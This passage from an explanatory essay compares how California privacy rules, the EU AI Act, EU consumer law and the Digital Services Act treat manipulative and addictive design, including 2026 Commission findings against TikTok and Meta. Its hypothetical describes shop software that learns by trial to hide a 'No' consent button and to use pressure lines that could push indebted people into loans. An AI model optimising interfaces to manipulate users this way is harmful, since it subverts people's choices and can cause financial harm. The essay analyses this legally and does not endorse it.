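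California's privacy rules are the most explicit about unintended effects. They define a "dark pattern" as an interface that has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, and consent obtained through one isn't valid. The business's intention is a factor but isn't decisive. If a business didn't intend the effect but knows about it and leaves it in place, the interface may still be a dark pattern, and deliberate ignorance also counts against the business. Both parts of this rule would count against the sales director who heard the analyst's warning and asked nothing further. However, the rules apply only to choices about personal data, such as whether to let a company sell it.

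### Applying the rules to the shopping app

The table shows how three of these rules would probably apply to the lamp company in four situations. In the last, the company lets its software redesign the screen that asks customers for permission to sell their data, and the software finds that hiding the "No" button gets the most permissions.

| Situation | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | EU consumer directive | California's privacy rules |
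|---|---|---|---|
| Basket line on the lamp page, found by trial | Allowed, because the harm is too small | Probably misleading | Don't apply |
| Basket line on the smoke-alarm page, found by trial | Allowed, because there is no significant harm | Probably misleading | Don't apply |
| The clerk's wrong date | Doesn't apply, because no AI is involved | Misleading | Don't apply |
| Hidden "No" button, found by trial | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Mainly a matter for data protection law | Dark pattern, so the consent is invalid |

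Tarsney's definition distinguishes between the two uses of the basket line, but the consumer directive treats them alike because it protects people's ability to make an informed choice, whether or not they end up with something they want.

The AI Act would become relevant if the company sold something more dangerous. Suppose it starts offering loans, and the software, working exactly as it did for lamps, selects the line "Four other people are applying for this loan right now". If the line pushes people who are already in debt into borrowing more than they can repay, the harm could well be significant.

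The AI Act also applies to both the provider of a system and the business that uses it, each within its own responsibilities. The European Commission expects the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against manipulation that it can reasonably foresee, and expects businesses using the chatbot not to bypass them. If the lamp company bought its text generator from another firm, neither could escape responsibility merely by blaming the other.

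### Enforcement against addictive feeds

The European Commission's main cases of 2026 against addictive design rely on another part of the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that endlessly rewarding people with new videos could push them into "autopilot mode". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said the Act makes platforms responsible for "the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

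The Commission turned next to Facebook and Instagram. In July, it issued preliminary findings telling their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

The third case is TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November, explains that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate",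 according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The findings are not final, and TikTok can contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission's reasoning is close to Graff's. The Commission doesn't need to show that anyone at TikTok wanted to make people miserable, only that the company failed to deal with a risk when it should have. According to Martin, TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found that it hadn't analysed them properly or set appropriate safeguards. TikTok can therefore hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen them. Companies might avoid looking for risks because whatever they write down can be used against them, but the Act requires them to look, so a company that found nothing because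 it never checked would also be in breach.

Even a final decision against TikTok would not establish that its feed manipulates people. A grieving man may have good reasons to watch one video after another about grief. The Commission argues that such a stream can damage his mental health, which could be true whether or not it bypasses his judgement.

The EU may also get a new law on such designs, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament asked for legislation against addictive design in 2023, according to its *Digital Fairness Act* page. The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026) recognise gaps in the present rules on manipulative interfaces and addictive features. Europe.Table's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reported in December that a public consultation had shown broad support for binding rules and that the Commission planned to present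 its proposal at the end of 2026.

Existing consumer law addresses some deceptive interface design, as the basket line shows, so AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, goes too far when it says that the law addresses neither deceptive nor addictive design. The claim is fairer for addictive design, since a feed can keep someone up until two in the morning without showing them anything misleading. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the consumer directive does treat continuing to scroll as a transactional decision, but the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

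Whoever drafts the new law will have to decide whether a design counts as "addictive" only if someone meant it to be, or whenever it has that effect. California's rule, which covers businesses that know of an effect and leave it in place, would be a workable compromise if companies also had to check for such effects.
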